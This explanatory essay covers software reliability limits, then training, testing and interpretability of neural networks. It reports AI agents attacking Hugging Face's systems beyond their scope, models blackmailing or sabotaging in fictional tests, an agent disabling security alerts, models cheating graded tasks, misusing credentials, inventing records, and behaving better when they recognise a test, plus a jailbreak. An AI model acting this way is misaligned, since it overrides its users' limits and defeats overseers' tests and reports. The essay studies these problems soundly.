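The usual target for an airliner's systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) showed that nobody can confirm such a rate by testing.

A machine must pass three million separate tests without a failure to give 95% confidence that it fails less than about once in a million uses. The same arithmetic applies to running time if a program fails at a steady average rate. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies side by side shortens this to about 340 years, but the test has to start again if anyone changes the program during that time.

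A good record in service is limited evidence of reliability for the same reason. The Space Shuttles flew 135 missions, totalling about 32,000 hours. Even a perfect record over that time would show only that the software fails less often than about once in 10,000 hours.

A program fails less often as programmers remove its errors, and Butler and Finelli also considered extrapolating that trend instead of waiting for the proof. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of its inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli set a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. For a program that handles ten inputs a second, that allows one failure in about 360 trillion inputs. If the trend continued, programmers would reach the target by removing 23 errors. But rarer errors take longer to appear, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000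 years.

Software is easier to test when it receives inputs rarely. If a program received only one input a day, and testers could run it ten times a second, they could test it to the same standard in about 16 months. Flight controls receive inputs far more often, as do most machines that have to react to the world as it changes.

The calculation treats the program as a black box, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone understands the program. Understanding provides a second kind of evidence. Aviation regulators ask how engineers specified, reviewed and tested the software, rather than demanding a billion hours of testing, and they rely on the judgement that such careful work makes dangerous errors very rare. As Butler and Finelli pointed out, nobody can confirm that judgement by experiment at such low rates, but people can examine the reasons for it.

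Developers of a trained network can describe how they trained and tested it, but they have no design that a reviewer can follow from the specification to the code. Butler and Finelli's result is therefore a bigger problem for networks than for written software. It applies only where people need such extreme reliability. A program that recommends films can fail once a day and still be acceptable, so it does not need a test lasting 340,000 years.

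### Versions that fail together

How much redundancy improves reliability depends on whether the redundant programs fail independently. Suppose three programs do the same task, each fails once in a million runs, and the system accepts any answer that two of them give. If the failures are independent, two or more programs fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, the system fails about once in 90 million hours. If the failures are not independent, Butler and Finelli calculate that the system might never fail, or might fail as often as once in 90 hours.

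It is reasonable to assume that separate computers wear out independently, but programming mistakes come from people, who tend to find the same things difficult. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification without discussing it. The programs had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million more and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

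Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, at the rates observed, more than one would have failed on about 126 tests. That happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed together. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

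About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, to find out whether three points lie on a straight line, several programs calculated the angle at one of the points and checked whether it was zero. The programmers had forgotten that the points also lie on a line if the angle is 180 degrees. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as other people.

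Knight and Leveson's own figures show that redundancy is useful, and they did not conclude otherwise. A system that ran the Virginia and California programs together, and stopped whenever they disagreed, would have caught at least 611 of the California program's 936 failures. Engineers already used pairs of programs in this way. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps and slats. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected, and the pilots could still land using backup procedures. Near Gothenburg, railway signals turned red if two programs disagreed. Like the Simplex design, this arrangement needs a safe state to fall back on, but nobody has to know which program is wrong or why.

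Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, and that people have begun to experiment with them. A cheap second version is worth having if it catches even some of the first one's failures. But students at universities on opposite coasts made the same mistakes, and programs from a single language model may well have even more mistakes in common.

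### Where the comparison with trained networks breaks down

Conventional software has parts that somebody can read and repair. CrowdStrike's engineers traced millions of crashes to one missing value, and the check they added also covers future patterns with the same defect. Programmers could improve the Shuttle's software over many years only because their repairs stayed in place. A trained network has no line of code where an engineer could add such a check. Developers can retrain it, but this adjusts many weights at once, so they have to find out afterwards what else has changed.

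Most neural networks compute continuous functions, which ought to make them better behaved than conventional software in one respect. Parnas wrote that systems described by such functions can contain no hidden surprises. But continuity guarantees only that a sufficiently small change in the input has a small effect, and in a large network "sufficiently small" may be too small to be useful. An image classifier can give a different answer when a picture is changed too slightly for a person to see.

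The other major difference is that conventional software doesn't pursue goals. Trying CrowdStrike's update on a few machines would have exposed the fault, because it would have crashed them just as it crashed customers' computers. But a network trained to achieve a goal might behave well in a trial for reasons that no longer apply afterwards. Testing and staged release both depend on early behaviour being representative of later behaviour.

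People can deliberately write conventional software that behaves differently when it is being tested. *The National Need for Software Understanding* (Ghormley, Amon and colleagues, 2025) includes the Volkswagen emissions scandal among its case studies. The software in the company's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and fully reduced pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, without needing to understand the software. But some people at Volkswagen knew about this, and investigators could question them and read the code. If training produced similar behaviour in a neural network, there might be nobody who knew about it for investigators to question.

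The record therefore supports some methods for networks much more strongly than others. Interlocks would have prevented the Therac-25 deaths whatever controlled the beam, and a train can be made to stop when two networks disagree, just as it can when two programs do. Staged release is still useful against ordinary faults. The record does not support the hope that networks will become as dependable as the Shuttle's software merely because engineers gain experience with them, since the Shuttle's engineers used their experience to read, review and repair its code.

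### Ordinary software is becoming more opaque

Written software may also be losing some of these advantages. *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (January 2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and two defence bodies, warns that manufacturers build software much faster than they can understand it. It defines software understanding as building and assessing systems, including AI systems, to verify what they do in normal, abnormal and hostile conditions. The agencies blame decades of investment in producing software without similar investment in analysing it.

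Ghormley and colleagues, at Sandia National Laboratories, call much of the software behind critical government work "largely inscrutable" and write that confidence in it rests mostly on assumption. One of their examples is a flight of twelve F-22 fighters from Hawaii to Japan in 2007. As the planes crossed the International Date Line, an unexpected condition in the software crashed an onboard computer, and the planes lost navigation, fuel and communication systems. Most of the experts at a 2023 workshop thought that tools for understanding software could become 10 to 100 times better, or more.

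That estimate is a collection of opinions, and the agencies had an interest in describing the problem in a way that would attract funding. Part of the opacity is only secrecy, because buyers often lack the source code or the legal right to analyse a program thoroughly. Even if manufacturers disclosed everything, reading the code would take time, and there is more of it every year. NASA's *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2026) therefore treats formal methods as essential and recommends using AI to help with verification.

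AI is also adding to the amount of code. Shape of Code points out that language models have made programs much cheaper to create. By 2026, these models were writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories.

This code is still much easier to understand than the network that wrote it. It has named parts, a person can read any piece of it, and programmers can repair it or prove things about it, as the teams behind seL4 and CompCert did with theirs. But AI systems can write code faster than people can read it, so a company that relies on them may have to leave some of the code unread or have another AI system review it. Large software has always depended on somebody understanding each part, even though nobody understood the whole. If AI systems both write and review a part, people may not understand it until it fails and an investigator reads it.

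## Training a machine to behave, and testing whether it does

A trained network has no line of code where engineers can add a check, so companies that make chatbots constrain them mainly through more training. They collect examples or descriptions of the behaviour they want, train the network on them, and then test it in other situations. None of this requires anyone to understand how the network works. But the constraint holds only as far as the network generalises the way its developers hoped.

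### Instructions, ratings and constitutions

A language model starts out as a program that continues text. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that such a model has no personality of its own and imitates whoever seems to have written the text it is given. Developers then train it to play one character all the time, usually a friendly assistant.

The simplest way to constrain this assistant is to put instructions, such as "do not give medical advice", before whatever the user types. The model usually follows them because training rewarded that, but nothing compels it to. It may also interpret them in ways nobody intended. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include notifications from a monitoring system, and disabled security alerts. Users can also write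 text that conflicts with the company's instructions. In February 2024 people found a message that made Microsoft's chatbot Copilot call itself SupremacyAGI and threaten them with torture. Microsoft blocked the trick within days.

Human ratings have a more lasting effect, because they change the weights. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second network, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices by scoring each answer. In the usual version, if answer A scores d points more than answer B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). That is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A is two points ahead. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

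The raters see only a small sample of possible answers. The reward model, which is itself opaque, estimates how they would rate the rest, and training the chatbot harder tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates. Großmann cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which stronger training against such a score first improved the answers, as measured by a better standard, and then made them worse.

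In 2022 Anthropic introduced a method that replaces many of these ratings with a written constitution. A model compares two answers and chooses the one that better fits a stated principle, providing the feedback that people would otherwise have given. Outsiders can read the principles and object to them, which is hardly possible with a hundred thousand separate ratings. But the model may not apply the principles consistently.

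Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, describe a chatbot that tells a parent to try giving a ten-year-old melatonin for a few weeks and doesn't suggest asking a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it judged this answer against a single rule about regulated advice, but found none when it used OpenAI's whole rulebook, which contains that rule. The models the researchers tested were almost always more lenient with a rule when it was part of a longer list, and all of them became less consistent as the list grew. Prompting them to reason in a structured way did not reliably help, but training them further and writing clearer rules did.

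Each of these methods gives the network only a finite sample of what people want. A model with a list of 100,000 word fragments could receive 10^100 different prompts of 20 fragments. Nearly all would be gibberish, but even if only one in 10^50 made sense, there would still be 10^50 sensible prompts. People can rate perhaps a few million answers. A constitution can cover every case with a sentence like "be honest", but the network learns what that sentence requires from a finite number of documents and exercises.

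Networks that have learned different things can do equally well on the sample. Suppose that, in training, raters press a button when, and only when, an answer satisfies them. A network that tries to satisfy people will then get the same score as one that tries to get the button pressed. Nobody can tell the two apart until a situation arises in which a network could get the button pressed without satisfying anyone.

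What a network learns from its examples also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents about a written specification of their values, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values because their specifications differed. This is encouraging for anyone who writes such specifications, but it also means that nobody can predict a model's values from the examples alone.

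### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published the best-known case of training that generalised in a way nobody wanted. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a narrow task, using examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it advised a bored user to try random expired medicines and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment; misalignment usually means an AI acting against its developers' intentions.

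It usually did not do this. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the widely quoted rate of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, which is probably the better estimate.

Betley and colleagues also ran two controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. Neither training on secure code nor training on insecure code in an educational setting had the effect. Since the educational code was still insecure, the model seems to have learned less from the code than from what it implied about the character writing it. In a later experiment, some of the same researchers trained a model to give birds their 19th-century names, and it began to express 19th-century opinions about women.

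Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, and compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o again behaved worse, most of all on a test of deception, where its rate of bad answers rose by 23 percentage points. Only two of the open-weight models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. Three others became misaligned in only one.

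They also saved copies of the models during training. In one run, the largest model had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before it showed any significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. But to know when to stop, developers must already be testing for the misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment only because they asked their coding model about subjects other than code.

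A remedy may also remove only the visible part of the problem. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, cite work in which some remedied models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when certain cues appeared. They also gave eight open-weight models 13 kinds of narrow training and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out any test item on the same subject as the training. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in quite different ways. Copies trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed, so the prompts did not cause the misbehaviour. However, Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each set of examples, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that a second run might have turned out differently.

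Researchers disagree about why the effect occurs. Training may strengthen a villainous character that the model had already learned to imitate, the model may infer bad intentions from the examples, or the training process itself may cause it. Domingues and colleagues write that nobody can yet test these explanations against one another, because the evidence for each comes from different models and data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that they could use a model's internal activity before the narrow training to predict how well it would answer particular questions afterwards. Developers might therefore be able to predict some side effects, at least for questions they think to ask.

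Bad behaviour also appears in real use. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to be solving a benchmark attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes one agent's reasoning, in which it noted that this was outside the intended scope and that its peers were doing it, and decided to continue. Since the agent had identified the limit, a clearer instruction would probably not have stopped it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

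Many people suspected that the cause was training on automatically graded tasks, some of which a model can pass only by cheating. Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment that Qi and colleagues at Anthropic published in August 2026. They trained a version of Claude on the worst such tasks they could find. It cheated readily whenever it could win a grade. On other tasks it behaved no worse than the ordinary version. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It complied with such requests only if the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

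It is unclear why training on insecure code made a model behave badly in general, while cheating stayed mostly within graded tasks. Astral Codex Ten suggests that cheating to pass a test may resemble the educational version of the insecure code, because the model has an explanation for its behaviour other than being a villain. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist suspects, partly from using the models every day, that habits a model follows without deliberating, such as a breathless writing style, carry over from training to ordinary use, but plans for reaching a goal do not. Both explanations came after the results, and developers cannot yet use either to predict what the next round of training will do.

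### Teaching reasons as well as answers

Some people in AI safety, including Yudkowsky, took emergent misalignment as good news, because if one bad habit can make a model worse in general, a few good ones might make it better in general. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that they may have been right.

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes took drastic actions in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI reads emails revealing that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair, which gives it the chance to blackmail him. Kutasov and colleagues used this test and two others, in which the AI could sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved 22% of the time on average. The researchers then gave the model different kinds of extra training.

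| Extra training | Word fragments | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in situations like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

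Every example in the second row showed an AI declining an opportunity very like the ones in the tests, yet the training made only a modest difference. Adding reasons helped much more. Training on the advice in the last row worked as well as training on 28 times as much material resembling the tests, although in the advice conversations the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. The quality of the advice mattered, since the rate was 19% without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution.

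Kutasov and colleagues also ran automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in the audits, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic released, showed the same pattern. Anthropic had trained it on cases like the tests, and it hardly ever resorted to blackmail in them, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training on the test can therefore be worse than doing nothing, because developers lose the warning that the test gave them while most of the misbehaviour remains.

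Another experiment trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, without using demonstrations of the assistant. This came before the usual training, and none of the texts dealt specifically with blackmail. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues think this works because Anthropic's earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. In their view, when the model had to read emails and use tools, it relied on what it had learned from other people's writing, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In support of this, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude.

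A model that still blackmails people in 19% of trials is not reliably constrained, and Kutasov and colleagues say that even Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% on these tests does not guarantee that it is. They also admit they do not fully understand why their methods work. The improvement survived further training by reward, but they chose tasks meant to make the model harmless, which were the most likely to preserve it. Companies also reward their models for success at coding and similar tasks, which may weaken the improvement. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, about a related project, acknowledges that the researchers did not test whether their gains would last through extensive training on other tasks.

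By December 2026, Anthropic's researchers sounded less hopeful. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This does not contradict the results on ethical advice, which concern particular tests of older models. But Lindsey had seen seven more months of such work at the same company, so it would be rash to treat those results as typical.

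### Tests that a model can recognise

Passing tests is good evidence only if the tests resemble real use. A test that the model detects may not meet that condition, even if its questions are realistic in every other way.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a one in ten chance that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, and a nine in ten chance that it always behaves well. If a model of the first kind would recognise half the tests, passing ten of them lowers the chance that the model is of that kind to about one in 9,000, because such a model would recognise all ten only once in 1,024 times. If it would recognise 99% of the tests, passing a hundred lowers the chance only to about 4%. If it would recognise every test, the chance stays at one in ten however many the model passes. These figures assume that recognising one test doesn't help the model recognise the next, which is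 optimistic if the same people wrote all of them.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) discusses an experiment by Lindsey's team on how Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour changes when it is less able to recognise a test. The model never misbehaved in tests that it recognised. When the researchers partly suppressed its recognition by altering the activity inside the network, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Altering a network can have other effects, so recognition may not account for the whole difference, but the original score of zero was clearly unreliable.

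Models can also learn about tests from their training text. Großmann cites a 2026 study by Deckenbach and colleagues, who trained models on texts that describe evaluation procedures. These models then refused more of the harmful requests in safety tests. Companies train their models on text from the internet, which contains many descriptions of such tests.

Models can behave worse when they are being tested. In 2026 OpenAI compared models' behaviour in tests with their behaviour in comparable real work, and found that the models that most often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real work than in the tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on how a model interprets the test's purpose. A model that treats it as a test of skill might ignore a warning to finish the task. Test scores can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.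 They were still useful for comparing models, since those that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real work.

Developers have several ways to depend less on artificial tests, but each has gaps. They can monitor models in real use, but a rare failure may take a long time to appear, and a safeguard that blocks an action also prevents developers from seeing what the model would have done next. They can have a new model continue a real conversation, but if it uses tools, another model has to invent the tools' replies, and a mistake in those can allow the model to detect the test. They can also have other AI agents search for situations in which a model misbehaves. OpenAI's auditing agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. A search like this can prove that a fault exists, but it can't rule out faults that the agents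 missed.

The problem is likely to grow, because more capable models are better at noticing that something in a test is artificial. Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment methods, wrote in 2026 that auditing was "starting to get really hard", according to Axios. He thought auditors would need new techniques, such as reading a model's internal state.

### Whether machines are easier to control than people

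In their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that AI would be easier to control than people are, because developers are in a far better position to shape behaviour than parents or employers. Developers can read and change every weight in a network, whereas nobody can read or adjust the connections in another person's brain. The training procedure calculates which small change to each weight would improve the result, and developers can also reward or correct any answer the network gives. Belrose and Pope put the risk that AI will cause human extinction at about 1%, according to *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, a reply by a more pessimistic writer.

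If they are right, opacity matters much less than it seems to, because the training procedure needs no understanding to find adjustments that no person could have worked out.

Their critics answered that training selects for behaviour that does well in training, and many different goals could produce that behaviour. *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control* objects that a machine can learn what people value without adopting those values as its own goals. It also questions whether success with machines less capable than people is good evidence about more capable ones. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* adds that developers can correct a mistake and try again only if they survive it.

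The two sides also disagreed about jailbreaks, the prompts users write to get a chatbot to break its rules. A commenter on the pessimistic reply argued that jailbreaks show people in control, since a person has to carry them out. But that person is the user, and the developer who set the rules has lost control of whether the chatbot follows them.

Later evidence supports Belrose and Pope on one important point, that ordinary training can improve a model's behaviour in situations quite unlike those it was trained on. Three million word fragments of advice is very little training data by industry standards. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) judged most current models "pretty well aligned". Such results count against the view that good behaviour extends no further than the training examples.

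The same evidence gives much less support to the idea that access to the weights amounts to control. Programmers cannot tell from the training procedure how its changes to the weights will affect answers that nobody has scored. Betley and colleagues chose every training example, yet their model's answers on other subjects surprised them.

The critics can point to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved well in the kind of test it had been trained for and worse in others. Their principle is correct, but it doesn't explain why training a model to give advice should stop it from committing blackmail, or why training it on insecure code should affect its opinion of Hitler. Training selects for good results on the sample, which doesn't determine how far the behaviour will spread or in which direction. Because of that uncertainty, a developer who needs a guarantee can't rely on training alone, but training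 has a good record for developers who need a lower failure rate and can measure it honestly.

Much of the remaining dispute concerns machines that do not exist yet. Another commenter on the pessimistic reply was also very optimistic about language models not much smarter than people, and worried mainly about systems far smarter than anyone. Hubinger likewise praised current models but worried seriously about future ones. Experiments on today's models cannot settle this dispute, but they are relevant to the assumption that developers will notice a failure in time to retrain. The Decoder reported that OpenAI took at least a week in July 2026 to realise that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own.

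## Looking inside the network

If a network's behaviour in tests is unreliable evidence, developers can also study what happens inside it while it runs. They can record every number it computes, repeat a run exactly, and change any part to see what difference it makes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious branch of interpretability, use this access to try to work out the steps by which a network produces its output. Success would make the network less opaque and might refute the second premise of the argument about opaque machines, that nobody knows what in the machine would produce an unwanted behaviour.

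### Three features in two units

Researchers first hoped that each unit of a network would represent one thing. Amodei recounts that they found units in image classifiers that responded to wheels, and a unit for cars that depended on wheel units being active below the body of the car. Most units in language models did not match a single thing in this way. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one unit in a small model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and the requests that browsers send to websites.

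The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by assigning each feature to a combination of units. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains why this is useful: with one feature per unit, a network of 1,000 units could represent at most 1,000 features.

Suppose a network has two units and has to keep track of three features of a text: whether it is about cats, tax or music. It can give each feature a direction, spacing the three evenly around a circle:

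```
cats  = ( 1.00,  0.00)
tax   = (-0.50,  0.87)
music = (-0.50, -0.87)
```

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the activity of each unit by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the two results, and replaces a negative total with zero. A text about tax produces the activity (−0.50, 0.87). The reading for tax is 0.25 + 0.75, or 1. The readings for cats and music are both −0.5, which the layer replaces with 0. The later layer has therefore recovered the right feature, even though only two units store all three.

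This stops working well when features occur together. A text about a tax on cats produces (0.50, 0.87), which gives readings of only 0.5 each for cats and tax. If all three features are present, their directions cancel and every reading is 0. But if each feature independently occurs in 1% of texts, only about 1% of texts with at least one feature have more than one, compared with 57% if each occurs in half of all texts. Superposition therefore suits features that are rare, as most concepts are.

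Somebody who looked at the first unit alone would learn little from it, because a value of −0.50 fits tax and music equally well.

### Finding features and reading them

In a real network nobody knows the directions beforehand, so developers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find them. It turns the recorded activity into a much longer list of numbers, one for each feature. It then approximately rebuilds the activity by multiplying each feature's direction by its number and adding the results. Its training score falls if the copy is inaccurate or if it uses many features at once.

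For the two-unit network, a list of three numbers would be enough. The most efficient way to rebuild (−0.50, 0.87) is to have a direction that points exactly that way and use it alone. If most texts are about only one of the three topics, training should therefore produce directions close to those for cats, tax and music.

The autoencoder does not name the features it finds, so a person, or more often now another AI system, reads the passages in which a feature is most active and decides what they have in common. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024. One feature stood for genres of music that express discontent. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts, of which 30 million would be about 3%.

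Feature names have not always proved accurate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a feature that researchers had labelled "God" might turn out to be active for anything vaguely awe-inspiring, or for text with no connection to religion. Different teams that mapped the same network also found different features. A feature's name is best treated as a hypothesis that researchers have tested mainly on the passages that suggested it.

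Another difficulty is volume, because even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, averaged a network's activity over a whole turn of a conversation before extracting features. In one test, a model was asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and it answered 95. The ordinary features mostly concerned digits and arithmetic, but the most active averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. In a wider comparison, an AI judge chose the averaged features as the better description of a turn 77% of the time. They were worse for identifying a particular turn among ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for the ordinary features, because averaging loses the details of the wording.

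A probe is much simpler, but its users have to know what they are looking for. In Astral Codex Ten's example, a network has three units, and their average activity is (0.8, 0, 0.35) when the text is about cats. That average defines a direction, and the probe measures how far any new activity points along it. For an activity of (0.7, 0.5, 0.2), it multiplies the matching numbers and adds the products to get 0.63. For (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) it gets about 0.12. With a cut-off of 0.4, it would detect cats in the first text but not in the second. Researchers usually include examples without the concept too, so that the direction reflects the difference between texts with the concept and texts without it.

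A probe learns whatever distinguishes the examples it is trained on. If every dishonest answer in its training set is about money, it may detect the topic of money instead of dishonesty. Yet simple methods have been hard to beat. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, partly because they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

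### Tracing a computation and changing it

An attribution graph shows how a network gets from one active feature to the next on a single prompt, which a list of those features does not explain. Researchers run the prompt, note which features are active, and calculate how much each contributes to features in later layers and to the output. If a feature has an activity of 4 and its connection to a later feature has a strength of 0.5, it contributes 2 to that later feature. Researchers then discard the small contributions and draw the rest as arrows.

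Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph runs from a feature for Dallas to one for Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. This suggests that the model works out the state first, rather than recalling a stored answer to this exact question. Researchers can test that by replacing the Texas feature with the one for another state. If the graph is right, the answer should change to that state's capital.

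Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that such graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful graph explains only some of the network's activity for one answer to one prompt, so it doesn't show how the network behaves on every prompt.

Replacing a feature is one form of steering. The simplest form is adding a direction to a network's activity while it runs. Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the resulting chatbot brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Steering shows that a direction affects behaviour rather than just correlating with it.

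Adding a direction can also have side effects, which superposition helps to explain. When the two-unit network processes a text about tax, adding twice the direction for cats changes the activity to (1.50, 0.87). This raises the reading for cats to 1.5, as intended, but also lowers the reading for tax from 1 to 0.

Steering lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognise tests, which exposed some misbehaviour. Nanda (2025) notes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering worked better for this than complicated methods.

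Another approach is to train networks that are easier to trace. In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI described small language models in which they had forced most of the weights to zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. One task was to close a piece of quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers removed everything the model did not need for this task, which left a circuit small enough to follow by eye. The circuit detects the opening mark, records whether it is single or double, and copies that to the end. It could still do the task by itself, and the full model failed at the task without those few connections.

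That explanation is unusually complete, but it covers an easy task in a small model. Sparse models also need far more computation than ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers had not found a way to keep large ones easy to understand.

### Whether single units are readable after all

In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped introduce the idea of superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. He returned to a famous unit in an image classifier that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and he now thinks it detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the unit also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

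Cammarata thinks most units that seem to mix concepts began with one job and extended it to related ones. For example, a unit that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also did a preliminary audit of neurons, the units in certain layers, in the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs as separate "poles". He estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand 2–4%.

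Two later studies support parts of this. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) comes from the start-up Goodfire, where Cammarata also works. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a related model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, an AI judge could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron was active for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for another about a Gospel, and in both cases it added "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

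In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the 90% isn't comparable with the 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL that Cammarata's own project had managed to interpret in 2023, although some readers took the two figures as a measure of progress. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. It reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL. That is still a large improvement, but part of it may come from a broader definition of what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose.

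If Cammarata is right, researchers can study a network directly and avoid the errors that autoencoders introduce. This would help less with constraining the network's behaviour, because the 2–4% of neuron poles that nobody can explain amount to 20,000 to 40,000 in every million. Nanda also objects that readable parts do not guarantee a readable whole, since a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when a neuron for socks is also active. Turing made the same point about people who grasp a fact and assume they have grasped its consequences.

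Cammarata answers that understanding accumulates as in a crossword, where each solved clue narrows down the others. He therefore thinks mapping a whole network may be easier than searching it for something vague like "deception". His most optimistic conclusion, which he calls highly speculative, is that this may be most of what the field needs.

### Audits for planted faults

Researchers can test whether such tools are useful by planting a fault in a model and asking other people to find it. Amodei describes an exercise at Anthropic in which one team gave a model a bad tendency, such as exploiting a loophole in its task, and several other teams had to find out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the teams would have done without the tools.

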